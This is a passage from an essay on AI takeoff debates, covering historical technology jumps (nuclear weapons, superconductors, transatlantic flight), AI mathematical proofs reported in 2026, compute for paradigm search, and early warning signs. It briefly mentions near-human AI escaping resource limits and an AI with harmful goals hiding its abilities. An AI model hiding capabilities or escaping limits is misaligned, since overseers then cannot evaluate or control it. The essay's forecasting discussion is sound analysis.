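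On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. That rate may be too low for modern technology, since some of the trends cover thousands of years and most of the jumps happened after 1800. But it suggests that predicting a jump in a particular technology requires specific evidence.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, and nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* says that making enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement. A new physical principle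 can therefore bring an enormous jump, but this case doesn't show that a small group can exploit one cheaply.

High-temperature superconductors are closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold, and the accepted theory seemed to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, superconducted up to around 30 kelvin. That was not far above the trend, but a related material passed 90 kelvin the following year, and others reached about 125 by 1988. People who understood why the first ceramic was surprising had about a year's warning of the jump, while those who watched only the temperature record had little.

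The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first one to cross was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. A new AI paradigm could likewise improve for years without breaking any record held by language models, though anyone who measured it separately could see the improvement.

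The survey also gives gradualists some support. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting small and uncertain ones, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. General usefulness may therefore jump less often than a single ability. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps. Chess progress was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

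These cases can't settle the dispute about AI. Alexander notes that each side can find comparisons that suit it, and Yudkowsky regards DeepMind's Go and protein-folding systems as jumps. But the survey is evidence against the views that technology never jumps and that an important new idea usually causes a jump. Grace also found that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump. If this quick observation holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

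### Could near-human AI find the new paradigm?

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would remain helpful tools, like programming software or a search engine, and would not find the next paradigm themselves. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against the general view behind this prediction.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. It concerns two numbers that can be calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the permanent's has no minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications,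 but the proofs show that the number of steps needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), calls this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Specialists had tried to solve this problem for decades, so AI can't have copied the answer. In another result, which is hard to credit to sheer computing power, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

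AI can sometimes make progress without a new idea. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 to raise a record for elliptic curves, a kind of equation in number theory. But the other results make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

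A better way of learning is harder to recognise than a proof. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, and mathematicians can verify a counterexample almost at once. But researchers have to compare a new learning method with a Transformer that has had years of refinement, and a poor result may only mean that the settings were wrong or the test was too small. Gundlach and colleagues found that even the Transformer's advantage is much smaller in small runs.

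Byrnes notes that researchers did not discover their mistake in balancing model size and data until 2022, partly because finding it took a series of expensive runs, even though the correction only changed the settings of a known method. Current AI agents might do no better, since in tests by Kirgis and colleagues they often gave up on sensible ideas after small experiments.

The amount of computation a fair test takes strongly affects how many tests a laboratory can run. Suppose a laboratory with 1.7 million H100s, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, sets aside 1% of them to look for a new paradigm. If Byrnes is right that ten chips can train a human-level system in two weeks, the laboratory could run about 44,000 full tests a year. If each test instead takes 10^24 operations, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could run only about 200 a year.

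The first case would suit near-human AI very well. Thousands of AI researchers could try strange ideas that no person would spend a year on. They could also set a goal that a computer can score, such as matching a Transformer's results with a hundredth of the data. The search would then be more like mathematics, where AI has already done original work. In the second case, AI would need good judgement about which ideas are worth testing, and having more AI researchers would help much less.

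This makes it harder to believe both that the new paradigm needs very little compute and that AI is unlikely to discover it, because experiments that use little compute are what automated researchers need. Byrnes could still be right that the missing idea is too unusual for a language model to propose, but that is much harder to defend after 2026. He also argues that it doesn't matter much who finds the paradigm, because the dangerous period comes afterwards. But it matters a great deal for whether near-human AI can escape its resource limits.

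### Early signs

Byrnes expects very few early signs. The new method would first appear in papers about toy models, or perhaps in a minor commercial use such as robotics. Its developers would have little reason to sell an early version, because they would not need money for large clusters and could spend their time improving the method. He thinks superintelligence could arrive before they had finished testing it. Meanwhile, language models could keep improving and attract nearly all the attention.

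It is easier to check his prediction that no language model will start and build a billion-dollar company without human help. If one does, he is wrong about what such models can do. His belief in a missing core becomes more plausible if models keep getting better at short, well-defined tasks but still need people to keep long projects on track.

Greenblatt's view implies much more warning. Developers would probably combine early forms of the new method with language models, and the first systems to do important work would likely be large and inefficient. Investors would have time to notice, and the computing power needed for a given ability would probably fall over years. Christiano would also expect much faster economic growth, but it may come too late to be a useful warning. Yudkowsky argues that regulation can keep a capable AI out of the economy, and that an AI with harmful goals might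 hide its abilities.

The most useful early sign would probably be a method that learns unfamiliar tasks from far fewer examples than a well-tuned Transformer, with an advantage that grows as researchers run larger tests. Like the first ceramic superconductor, it would surprise specialists before it broke any important record. If the method then began to do intellectual work that language models could not, Byrnes would expect superintelligence within two years. Greenblatt would expect developers to spend longer making an expensive and uneven system more efficient.
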